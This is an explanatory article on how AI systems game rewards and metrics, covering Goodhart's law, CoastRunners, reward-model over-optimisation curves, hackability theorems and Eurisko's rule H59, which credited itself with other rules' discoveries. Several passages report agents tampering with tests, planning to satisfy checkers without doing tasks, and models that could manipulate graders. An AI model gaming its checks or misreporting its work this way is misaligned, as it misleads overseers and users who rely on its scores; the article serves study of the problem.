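# How AI systems game reward and usage metrics

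## What counts as gaming a metric?

Gaming a metric means raising a number that people use to judge or reward a system, without producing more of what they wanted the number to track. People do this in hospitals, factories and government departments. AI systems do it too, and it matters because developers use numbers to guide these systems at nearly every stage: rewards in training, test scores, user ratings, and usage counts after release. Researchers call the gaming *reward hacking* when the number is a reward or score that developers use to train or test a system.

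A *metric* here is any number people use to judge a system or decide what it receives. Their *true aim* is what they actually want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy* is a metric that stands in for a true aim and captures only part of it. Most metrics in machine learning are proxies, as Rogero (2026) points out in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a briefing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, test scores for competence, and passing unit tests (small programs that check a piece of code) for working software.

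### Where the scores come from

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, usually called an agent, acts in a setting such as a game or a simulator and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent to make the actions that led to high reward more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. Nobody shows the agent how to do the task, so it ends up with whatever behaviour collected the most reward. This is the behaviour its designers wanted only to the extent that the reward reflects what they wanted.

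A video game comes with a points counter that can serve as the reward, but developers have to build a reward for a language model, the kind of program that produces text in a chatbot. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the usual ways to do this. In one, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use those comparisons to train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. Its output becomes the reward. Developers can also replace the human judges with another AI model. In mathematics and programming, they often use an automatic checker, which compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against tests.

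Each method leaves something out. A reward model reduces many different preferences to a single number, so a response can score well for its confident tone or neat formatting rather than its substance. An AI judge has its own blind spots. An automatic checker evaluates only the result, so although it seems more reliable, Wang and colleagues note that it can score a lucky guess with an invented derivation as highly as a sound proof.

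A *grader* is anything that turns a system's work into a score, whether a program, a model or a person. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance, so one task can have several graders, each scoring a different aspect. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, with graders, that developers use to compare systems.

A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out tasks in many steps, while a plain chatbot can only reply. An agent may have access to the files or programs that score it, which gives it ways to raise its score that a chatbot lacks.

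### Judging and allocating

People sometimes use a metric only to find out how well something works, and sometimes to decide who gets money, computing time or a renewed contract. The same metric often serves both purposes. When it is used to allocate resources, the party being measured gains from a higher number, regardless of what produced it.

In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Christopher Hood and Barbara Piotrowska, who study public administration at Oxford, compare the true amount of government spending in a category with the amount officials report. The two are likely to agree where nobody gains from misreporting. But if the government promises to protect a category from cuts, officials have a reason to move as much spending as they can under that heading, and the reported figure rises above the true one. For an unpopular category, such as administration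 costs, they have a reason to report less than the true amount. Outsiders then can't reliably compare figures from before and after the promise, because they can't tell how much of a change is in spending and how much is in labelling. The evidence comes from official documents, three case studies and more than 100 interviews, all concerning one country. However, international assessments rate the UK's public accounts fairly highly, so poor bookkeeping is not an obvious explanation for the findings.

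The same reasoning applies to a *usage metric*, a count of activity, such as plays, downloads or calls to a program, that people take as a sign of value. People have little reason to inflate a download count that is only used as a description. Once payments depend on the count, someone gains from every extra download, including downloads that serve no user.

Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, even if the system has no interest in its own reward. A shortcut that scores well therefore spreads as readily as honest work that scores well, and more readily if the shortcut is easier to find. A learned system has a "stake" in its metric roughly in the sense that the metric determines which of its behaviours survive. The people around it may have an ordinary stake, since a developer whose model leads a benchmark can expect customers.

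### Ninety tickets closed, sixty solved

An AI system games a metric when it raises the number by means that don't advance the goal behind it. For example, a company might judge its support chatbot by how many of every 100 customer requests it closes. At first the bot closes only the 60 requests it solves. Later it also closes 30 that it hasn't solved. The metric rises from 60 to 90, but the benefit to customers stays at 60.

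The benefit might even fall, since a customer whose ticket stays open at least keeps a place in the queue. Some formal work that Wang and colleagues cite uses a stricter definition, under which reward hacking occurs only when pursuing the proxy lowers performance on the true aim. The looser definition is more practical here because it lets the company call the 30 closures gaming without first proving that they did harm.

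If the bot had learned to solve 15 more tickets, both figures would have risen from 60 to 75, which would be a real improvement. The company could not tell from the closure count alone whether the bot had improved or gamed the metric. It needs a *held-out check*, a second measure of the true aim that developers did not train the bot on and the bot cannot see. Calling a random sample of customers to ask whether their problems were solved would be enough.

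Surprising behaviour alone does not show that a system is gaming a metric. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind, compares two surprising solutions. In one, a simulated robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. In the other, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which astonished human experts and proved pivotal in the game. The two cases differ in whether the stated objective matched what the designers wanted, though Krakovna and colleagues concede that such cases lie on a spectrum with no objective way to draw the line. A low score can also mislead. Anthropic describes a model that failed an evaluation as written but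 found a better solution for the user.

Honest mistakes also make a metric less accurate. The bot may read "thanks, I'll try that" as a sign of success and close five tickets too many, or it may just as easily leave open five that it had solved. The score doesn't cause these mistakes, and they can raise or lower it. But if the company trains the bot with closures as its reward, wrong closures are rewarded and missed ones aren't, so the wrong closures multiply. The error has then become gaming, even though no one chose it. A useful test is whether the behaviour would persist if closures were no longer rewarded.

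Leaked test questions, which researchers call contamination, produce a similar gap. Suppose the company tests its bot on 100 old tickets whose answers were on a public forum that went into the bot's training data. The bot might get 90 of those right and still solve only 60 of every 100 new ones. The score is inflated because of how somebody collected the data, and the bot is simply answering from what it has learned, so contamination is best treated as a defect of the test. A developer who put the questions into the data to raise the score has gamed the benchmark, as has an agent that searches for the answers during the test. However, Wang and colleagues list "benchmark overfitting", or fitting a model too closely to a particular test, as a form of reward hacking, so two authors who count cases of hacking may not be counting the same thing.

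"Gaming" has no agreed definition, even among scholars of government. Hood and Piotrowska use it only for conduct that bends the rules without clearly breaking them, much as tax avoidance stops short of tax evasion. Their classic illustration is a cartoon, perhaps apocryphal, from the Soviet magazine *Krokodil*, in which a nail factory meets a target set in tons by making one gigantic nail. They count this as gaming because the nail is real and no rule forbids it, but they would not count fabricated figures. Writers on AI use the word more broadly. Rogero includes agents that tamper with the tests that check their work and agents that attack outside computer systems in apparent pursuit of a better score. The broader definition is more useful to anyone who relies on a metric, because a forged result misleads them as much as one gamed within the rules.

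### The boat that never finished

The best-known early example in reinforcement learning comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect racing ability and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

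In a boat-racing game, an agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way and did not finish the race. Its score was still 20 percent higher on average than that of human players, so anyone who looked only at the score would have concluded that it raced better than people do.

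The fault lay in the choice of score. Krakovna and colleagues classify the case as a failure of *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent small rewards along the way so that it has something to learn from before it first reaches the goal. Here the small rewards added up to more than the agent could get by racing, so circling became the best available policy. The result was a success as reinforcement learning, since the algorithm found a high-scoring strategy, and a failure only as a way to win races. OpenAI said that proxies often work well. It suggested that the agent could learn from human demonstrations instead, or that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

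### Intent is a separate question

In the technical sense, a system can game a metric without having a plan or knowing what the metric was for, although the everyday phrase implies both. The agent in the boat race need not have understood what a race is or decided to cheat. Rogero says that simple algorithms of that period found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and that training then reinforced it because it scored well.

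Even an image classifier, which does not act in the world, can game a metric. Rogero cites a 2018 study of models that learned to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from labelled examples, without reinforcement learning. The models picked up on which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others, and they did much worse on unfamiliar scans. This fits the definition of gaming because the models improved their measured accuracy in a way unrelated to recognising disease, though it would be odd to call that dishonest.

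Some recent language-model agents are a harder case because they write working notes before they act, and the notes sometimes contain an explicit plan to satisfy the checker without doing the task. Rogero describes many cases from 2026 as looking "deliberate and premeditated". That description needs its own evidence, including what the notes contain, whether the agent had read an instruction forbidding the shortcut, and whether it took steps to hide what it did. A company can establish that the bot closed 30 tickets without solving them before answering these questions, but intent matters more when the company has to decide what the bot might do next.

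### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the usual name for the general problem, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation. Of the several ways to measure the money supply, each country tended to choose the one that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income. The United Kingdom adopted a new approach to monetary management in 1971, and the economist Charles Goodhart examined the results in a paper first published in 1975. The reprinted version, *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), calls the experience of operating the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy".

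By 1975 many of the statistical relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), his short account of the episode, Goodhart allows that some deterioration was to be expected after the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973 and 1974, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures governments had chosen as targets. He therefore proposed, as a joke, a law under his own name at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

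Later writers reworded Goodhart's law. Keith Hoskin, in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), an essay on the history of accountability, gave it as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern took it up in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, and wrote the version most people now know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

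Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two quantities, money and income, that fails when a government uses it to control policy outcomes. Strathern's popular version is about measures of performance, and it sounds more absolute because it omits the words "tend to". It fits AI more closely, since a reward or a benchmark score is a measure of performance, but it overstates the case, because many targets remain informative for a time.

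*Goodhart's law* suggests that the relationships broke down because people who know about a target have a reason to change their behaviour to meet it. Goodhart adds that authorities who have set a target like to show success, and may overlook manipulation that helps them do so. He acknowledges that his original remark rested on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis. Luck could also explain what he observed. If officials select a relationship because it has looked the steadiest so far, its steadiness was probably partly luck, and it may weaken later even if nobody games it.

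## Why does a useful measure fail when it is optimised?

Goodhart's law predicts that a measure will deteriorate once people use it for control, but it does not explain how. Later researchers have described several mechanisms, and some have measured how soon the damage begins. The simplest can occur whenever time is limited and the measure covers only part of the job, even if everyone is honest.

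### Divided effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account in economics. It studies an employer whose workers have several tasks, some of them hard to measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in order to drill the basic skills that the tests covered. Earlier models could not represent this objection because they gave the worker a single task, so stronger incentives produced more effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assumed instead that the burden on the worker depends on total effort across all tasks, so higher pay for one task draws attention away from the others.

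Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between real work and display, meaning activity that only looks productive to the grader. Each hour of real work adds 1 to both the metric and the true value, while each hour of display adds 3 to the metric and nothing to the true value.

| How the agent spends 10 hours | Metric | True value |
|---|---|---|
| All real work | 10 | 10 |
| All display | 30 | 0 |
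| 4 hours of display, 6 of real work | 18 | 6 |

Each hour that the agent shifts from work to display raises the metric by 2 and lowers the true value by 1, so an agent that maximises the metric spends all its time on display. If a rule caps display at 4 hours, the agent spends all 4 on display and the other 6 on work. The metric then rises from 10 to 18, which looks like a large improvement, but the true value falls by 40 percent.

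The metric was perfectly accurate as long as the agent did only real work, so a check at that stage would have found nothing wrong. Strong incentives alone don't cause the failure. Under the same pressure, the same agent would have kept doing real work if an hour of display had added only 0.9 to the metric.

Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance, even when good measures of some tasks exist. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity weakens as competing activities become harder to measure. An employer can also encourage a task by restricting whatever competes with it, as the cap on display does. Another option is to split the job, giving one worker the easily measured tasks and another the rest.

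Their worker dislikes effort and risk, which may not be true of a language model. The argument about divided effort still applies, because an AI system also has limited resources, such as the length of an answer or the number of steps in a task, and training favours whichever use of them scores best. The fixed wage has no counterpart, because an employee on a fixed wage may still do the job properly, but a reinforcement-learning algorithm learns nothing if every action gets the same reward.

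### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Real proxies fail in more varied ways than the one in the example, where an hour of display always misled the grader by the same amount. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

**Regressional** failure comes from noise. If a score equals true quality plus random error, picking the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero, with equal variance. Answers that score 4 will then have an average quality of 2, because error accounts for half of the variance in scores. If the error variance were only a quarter of the quality variance, the average would be 3.2.

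Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also fairly mild, since in this example higher-scoring answers are still better on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and calls it the easiest of the four kinds of failure to overcome. Anyone who knows how noisy the score is can discount the score accordingly.

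**Extremal** failure occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the relationship between proxy and goal. Suppose a reward model learns from answers of up to 200 words that each 100 words are worth one point, but the true value of an answer of x hundred words is x − 0.05x². At 200 words the model gives 2 points and the true value is 1.8, a difference that would be hard to notice among noisy ratings. At 1,000 words the model gives 10 points, but the true value peaks at 5. At 2,000 words the model gives 20 points and the true value is zero. The proxy fails in this example because its formula is too simple. A proxy can also fail because the relationship itself changes at some boundary, as when a wind gauge begins to read too low in winds beyond its design limit.

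**Causal** failure occurs when someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Suppose that 50 of 100 answers cite sources and 80 percent of those are correct, while only half of the 50 without citations are correct, for a total of 65 correct answers. The answers with citations are more reliable because of the research behind them, which also produced the citations. A developer who notices that cited answers are more often correct trains the model to add citations to every answer, hoping to get 80 correct. If the model adds the citations without doing the research, all 100 answers will have citations, but still only 65 will be correct. Display in the ten-hour example also raises the metric directly, without increasing the value.

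**Adversarial** failure involves another party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant use the story, perhaps only a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India. Suppose a district has 1,000 wild cobras and the authorities pay for 500 dead ones. Hunters supply 100 of these. People who breed cobras for the bounty supply the other 400 and keep 300 more alive as stock. Going by the bounties paid, officials would think half the cobras were gone, but the district now has 1,200, of which 900 are wild and 300 are captive. The other party can use any of the mechanisms above, so this category describes who causes the failure more than how it happens. The form that worries AI researchers requires a model that can actively manipulate the grader.

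### Hackable proxies

Every proxy leaves something out, which raises the question of whether any proxy is safe to optimise without limit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this question precise. An agent's *policy* specifies how likely it is to take each action in each situation. A proxy is *hackable* if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward, and *unhackable* otherwise.

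The paper's main illustration is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen. The robot has eight possible plans, one for each combination of rooms, and no switch between them raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. The proxy is therefore safe, even though it omits a third of what the owner wants. If the proxy counts only the attic, however, the robot can switch from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, which raises the proxy from 0 to 1 and lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.

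A proxy that treats unequal things as equal can also be safe or unsafe. For example, a proxy that gives 1 point for every room is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points. If the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, the proxy becomes hackable, because it scores the other two rooms together above the kitchen even though the kitchen is worth more.

The two-room proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 in true reward. Another robot tosses a coin each day, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails, so it averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Switching from the kitchen to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

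Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. When the agent can choose any *stochastic* policy, meaning one that may involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

The argument relies on the agent being able to mix policies. If a pair of rewards is unhackable, one policy can be best on both and another worst on both, so we can rescale each reward to run from 0 to 10. Suppose a third policy scores 6 on the proxy and 4 on the true reward. An agent that tosses a coin at the start, then follows either the best or the worst policy throughout, averages 5 on both. Switching from this mixture to the third policy raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1, so the pair is hackable, which contradicts the assumption. An unhackable pair must therefore give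 every policy the same score on both scales. This short version assumes the agent can remember its coin toss, but Skalse and colleagues give a longer proof for agents without memory. They also show that the result still holds if we consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only policies that choose actions with almost no randomness.

With a finite list of policies, safe proxies can exist that are not copies of the true reward, as with the robot's eight plans. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition in the original theorem. The corrected condition is that the policies must not all fall on one straight line when we plot each one by how often it takes each action in each situation.

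The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will find it or that much would be lost if it did. The definition also counts changes that hardly matter in practice. A dishwashing reward would be hackable if the robot could somehow solve climate change instead of washing the dishes, though Skalse and colleagues point out that the robot is very unlikely to discover this while learning to wash dishes. They accept that their definition may be too strict, and wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. In an earlier experiment they cite, hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

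*Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as too restrictive and proposes another. It also points out that some rewards were never good proxies, and people may not want to call it hacking when optimising one of these lowers the true reward. Nearly all proxies are useful but hackable, so the practical question for a developer is how hard to optimise them.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

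To answer that, researchers need a measure of how much optimisation has changed a model. They usually use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs. If P is the trained model and Q is the model it started as, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. Each term compares how likely an output is now with how likely it was before, and the sum weights these comparisons by how often the trained model produces each output. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*.

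Suppose a model gives a short answer half the time and a long answer half the time before training, and the long answer 90 percent of the time afterwards. The divergence measures how much the behaviour has changed, regardless of whether the change is good. Here it is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if nothing had changed, and infinite if the trained model produced something that the original never could.

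### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this measure to track what happens as a model is optimised for an imperfect reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) instead and treated its scores as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

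The experiments used two kinds of optimisation. In *best-of-n* selection, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the one with the highest proxy score is delivered. This leaves the model unchanged, but the delivered answers diverge from its ordinary answers by log n − (n − 1)/n. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself, using the proxy's score as the reward.

In both cases the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward followed these curves:

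- for best-of-n selection, d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, d(a − b·log d)

The value of a reflects how much the proxy helps at first, and b reflects how quickly its errors take over. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

For a best-of-n example, take a = 1 and b = 0.25. These values are only illustrative.

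| d | KL divergence | Number of answers, n | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to selecting the answer with the highest proxy score from roughly 147. By d = 4, the selected answer is on average no better than one chosen at random. Choosing from just six answers gives three-quarters of the maximum gain, so stopping far too early loses much less than continuing indefinitely.

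The last row is an extrapolation, because nobody has checked the curve at 24 million answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000, where d is a little over 3. The formula predicted the new results well, which is better evidence than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

With the same values of a and b, the reinforcement-learning curve would not peak until d is about 20. The later peak doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because a and b differ between the methods and reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for a similar improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable way to compare two stages of the same training run, but not different kinds of optimisation.

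Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so they could be optimised further before the true reward fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. When the language model being optimised had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, it started out better and so gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

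Gao and colleagues used the four kinds of failure to explain their curves. The true reward at first rose more slowly than the proxy, which they attributed partly to regressional failure. They attributed most of its later decline to extremal failure. Ordinary noise, as in the earlier example, could not cause this decline, because it only makes gains smaller than they appear. The researchers did not expect adversarial failure because their models were too weak for it, but they warned that the curves might not hold for models that could manipulate a grader.

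The experiment also cannot show what happens when human raters approve of the wrong things, because the gold model stands in for those raters. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the work to methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods well, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. That study measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, which is itself a proxy.

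### Why rare, enormous errors are worse

Developers often limit KL divergence during training because they assume that a proxy is reliable for answers close to those the original model would give. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether this is true depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. The error distribution has a *light tail* if the probability of an error falls at least exponentially as its size increases, and a *heavy tail* if it falls more slowly than any exponential.

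Suppose the proxy overrates an answer by more than t points with probability 1/t², which is a heavy tail. One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000, and these errors average 2,000. If training makes such answers appear once in every hundred, the average score rises by about 20 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, because 99 percent of the answers are the same as before. Larger errors can produce the same gain with an even smaller divergence. One answer in a trillion has an error above a million, and training needs to produce these only once in 100,000 answers to raise the average by 20 points, with a KL divergence of less than 0.0002 nats.

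In both cases the model's true performance has hardly changed, because nearly all of its answers are the same. The trick doesn't work when the errors have a light tail. For example, if the probability of an error above t is e^(−t), the same 20-point gain requires about 20 nats, however extreme the errors the model exploits.

Kwa and colleagues proved in general that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL divergence from the original model arbitrarily close to zero. They call it *catastrophic Goodhart* when the proxy reward grows without limit but the true value is no higher than the original model's. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may not produce them.

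Heavy-tailed error also undermines simple selection, which keeps only the answers that score above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the remaining answers grows without limit if quality has no upper limit and the error is independent of quality and has a light enough tail. If the error's tail is heavy, and heavier than that of quality, average quality eventually falls back to where it started. When true quality rarely exceeds 3, an answer that scores 1,000 almost certainly does so because of one enormous error.

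Optimising a proxy can harm the goal it stands for. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation does nothing for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal.

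The scores from real reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score tens of thousands of random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked approximately normal, although the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. Using the best string they found for 1 percent of answers would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, while adding more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the original language model.

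That is reassuring about those two models, but not about every reward. A light tail in the scores is evidence of a light tail in the errors, but not proof. The favourable theorems also assume that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. A reward with a fixed maximum rules out this catastrophe, because no single answer can earn an enormous score. An agent can still game such a reward, for example by fooling a pass-or-fail test every time without ever scoring more than 1.

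### When optimising a proxy stays harmless

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) examines this rise and fall mathematically for best-of-n selection and some related methods. Under its assumptions, the average true reward can change direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. It may rise and then fall, as in the curves above, but it may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The paper describes reward hacking as inevitable for these methods, but its theorem allows for steady improvement. The shape depends on how true quality varies with the proxy score. If answers with higher scores are better on average, right up to the highest scores, stronger selection keeps raising the true reward.

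This gives developers a reason to look for a single best stopping point, but not to assume that every proxy has one. They need a held-out check to find it, because proxy scores keep rising in all four cases.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the limit on KL divergence. More optimisation helps until K reaches roughly log M. Beyond that, the amount of data limits the gain, and further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

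The formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested how true reward depends on the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the one Gao and colleagues used. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest true reward that each could reach. The square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, fitted the results far better than M or its square root, but for the smallest proxy it was barely distinguishable from plain log M. With noisy labels it still explained about 95 percent of the variation, but plain log M fitted the smallest proxy very slightly better. The evidence is therefore stronger for the broad conclusion that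 extra data help slowly than for the exact formula. The preferences were again synthetic, and the experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model instead of training it.

Their mathematical model also contains a proxy that does no harm however far it is optimised. It scores each answer with the best estimate of its true reward, given all the available comparisons. This applies the discount for noise from the basketball example perfectly to every answer, so on average the agent's chosen answer is as good as its score. More optimisation eventually stops helping because the data are limited. A real reward model is not guaranteed to be harmless in this way, because its scores are guesses for answers unlike any in its training data, and optimisation leads towards those answers.

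Wang and colleagues try to draw these results together with their *proxy compression hypothesis*, which attributes reward hacking to three forces. First, training compresses many human concerns into a simple score. Second, optimisation pushes the model towards answers that score well but lack what the score omits. Third, the model and its grader adapt to each other over repeated training rounds, which can entrench their shared blind spots.

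The evidence for the first two forces, compression and optimisation, is good, with some qualifications. Compression alone isn't enough to cause harm, since the cleaning robot's proxy ignored a whole room and remained safe across all eight plans. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, optimisation raised the true reward at first and later lowered it. Those experiments can't test the third force, because each proxy stayed fixed while the language model was optimised against it.

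Wang and colleagues also intend the hypothesis to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models become more capable. The 2022 results from Gao and colleagues don't show this, because the larger language model peaked at nearly the same point as the smaller one. However, the study compared only two sizes, and neither model could inspect its grader or edit the tests it had to pass.

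## How can a program inflate its own claim on resources?

Some programs divide computing time among their own parts according to how useful each part has seemed. A part that can influence its own rating can get more time without doing more useful work. The best-known case is Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford University in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Its parts could rewrite the code that rated them.

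### Rules that work on rules

Eurisko tried to make discoveries by applying *heuristics*, rules of thumb about what is worth trying. One was to look for a more general version of any operation that had often succeeded. Lenat's earlier program, AM, had explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics. The share of its new concepts that were any good later fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a journalist's account that draws on interviews with Lenat. AM had moved into areas of mathematics that its heuristics did not cover, so Lenat designed Eurisko to work on its heuristics as well. One heuristic could examine another, make a modified copy of it, and raise or lower its rating.

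*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program's ratings affected computing time. Eurisko stored each rule or concept as a record with named entries, including a rating from 0 to 1,000 called Worth. It chose a topic, then a task within it, then the rules that might help with the task. It ran those rules until they had all finished or the task's time limit ran out. Other things being equal, it preferred rules with higher Worth.

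Eurisko's ratings were meant to follow results. For example, the program spent some time comparing energy guns, a weapon in a war game, with other weapons. Little came of it, so Eurisko lowered its rating of the guns as a research subject from 500 to 400. It lowered a separate rating, of their usefulness in battle, from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to withstand the guns.

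Eurisko could also catch some rules that appeared relevant more often than they were. Each rule had a quick test of whether it might be relevant to a task and a slower test of whether it really was. Eurisko once modified a rule called H12 by changing "and" to "or" in its quick test. The new version passed its quick test much more often than H12 did, but it passed the slower test no more often. Eurisko detected this, deleted the new version, and created several rules that would have prevented the change.

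### Rule H59

One of the first rules that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat could not see at first what made the rule so good. He monitored it and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with high worth, "this rule put its own name down as one of the discoverers", so it received credit for discoveries that other rules had made.

Other accounts differ slightly about what H59 claimed to have created. Johnson refers to new concepts in general, and some later writers refer to other heuristics. Lenat himself mentions only conjectures.

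In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this was a causal failure. Being on the list of discoverers was good evidence that a rule was useful, as long as the list contained only real discoverers. H59 raised its rating by writing itself onto the list. When the modified version of H12 exaggerated its relevance, Eurisko still had an accurate record to check the claim against, but H59 falsified the record itself.

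Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent. The rules had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually moved a small amount of code to a level that the rest of the system could not modify.

Another faulty rule called for eliminating every rule that Eurisko had created. It needed no such fix, because it happened to be one of the first rules the program eliminated.

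### How reliable is the record?

Eurisko is famous mainly for winning a war game. In the Traveller tournament, players designed fleets of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than 100 pages of rules. In 1981 and 1982, Lenat entered fleets he had designed with Eurisko, and won the national tournament both times.

Eurisko was good at finding loopholes in the tournament's rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 on board, which was still enough. This served Lenat's aim, which was to win the tournament, not to learn about naval warfare. The organisers evidently had different aims, because they changed the rules to remove the loopholes.

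It is hard to tell how much of the success was Eurisko's. Lenat reviewed the results after every 12 hours or so of machine time, removing rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with about 60 percent of the win and the program with 40 percent.

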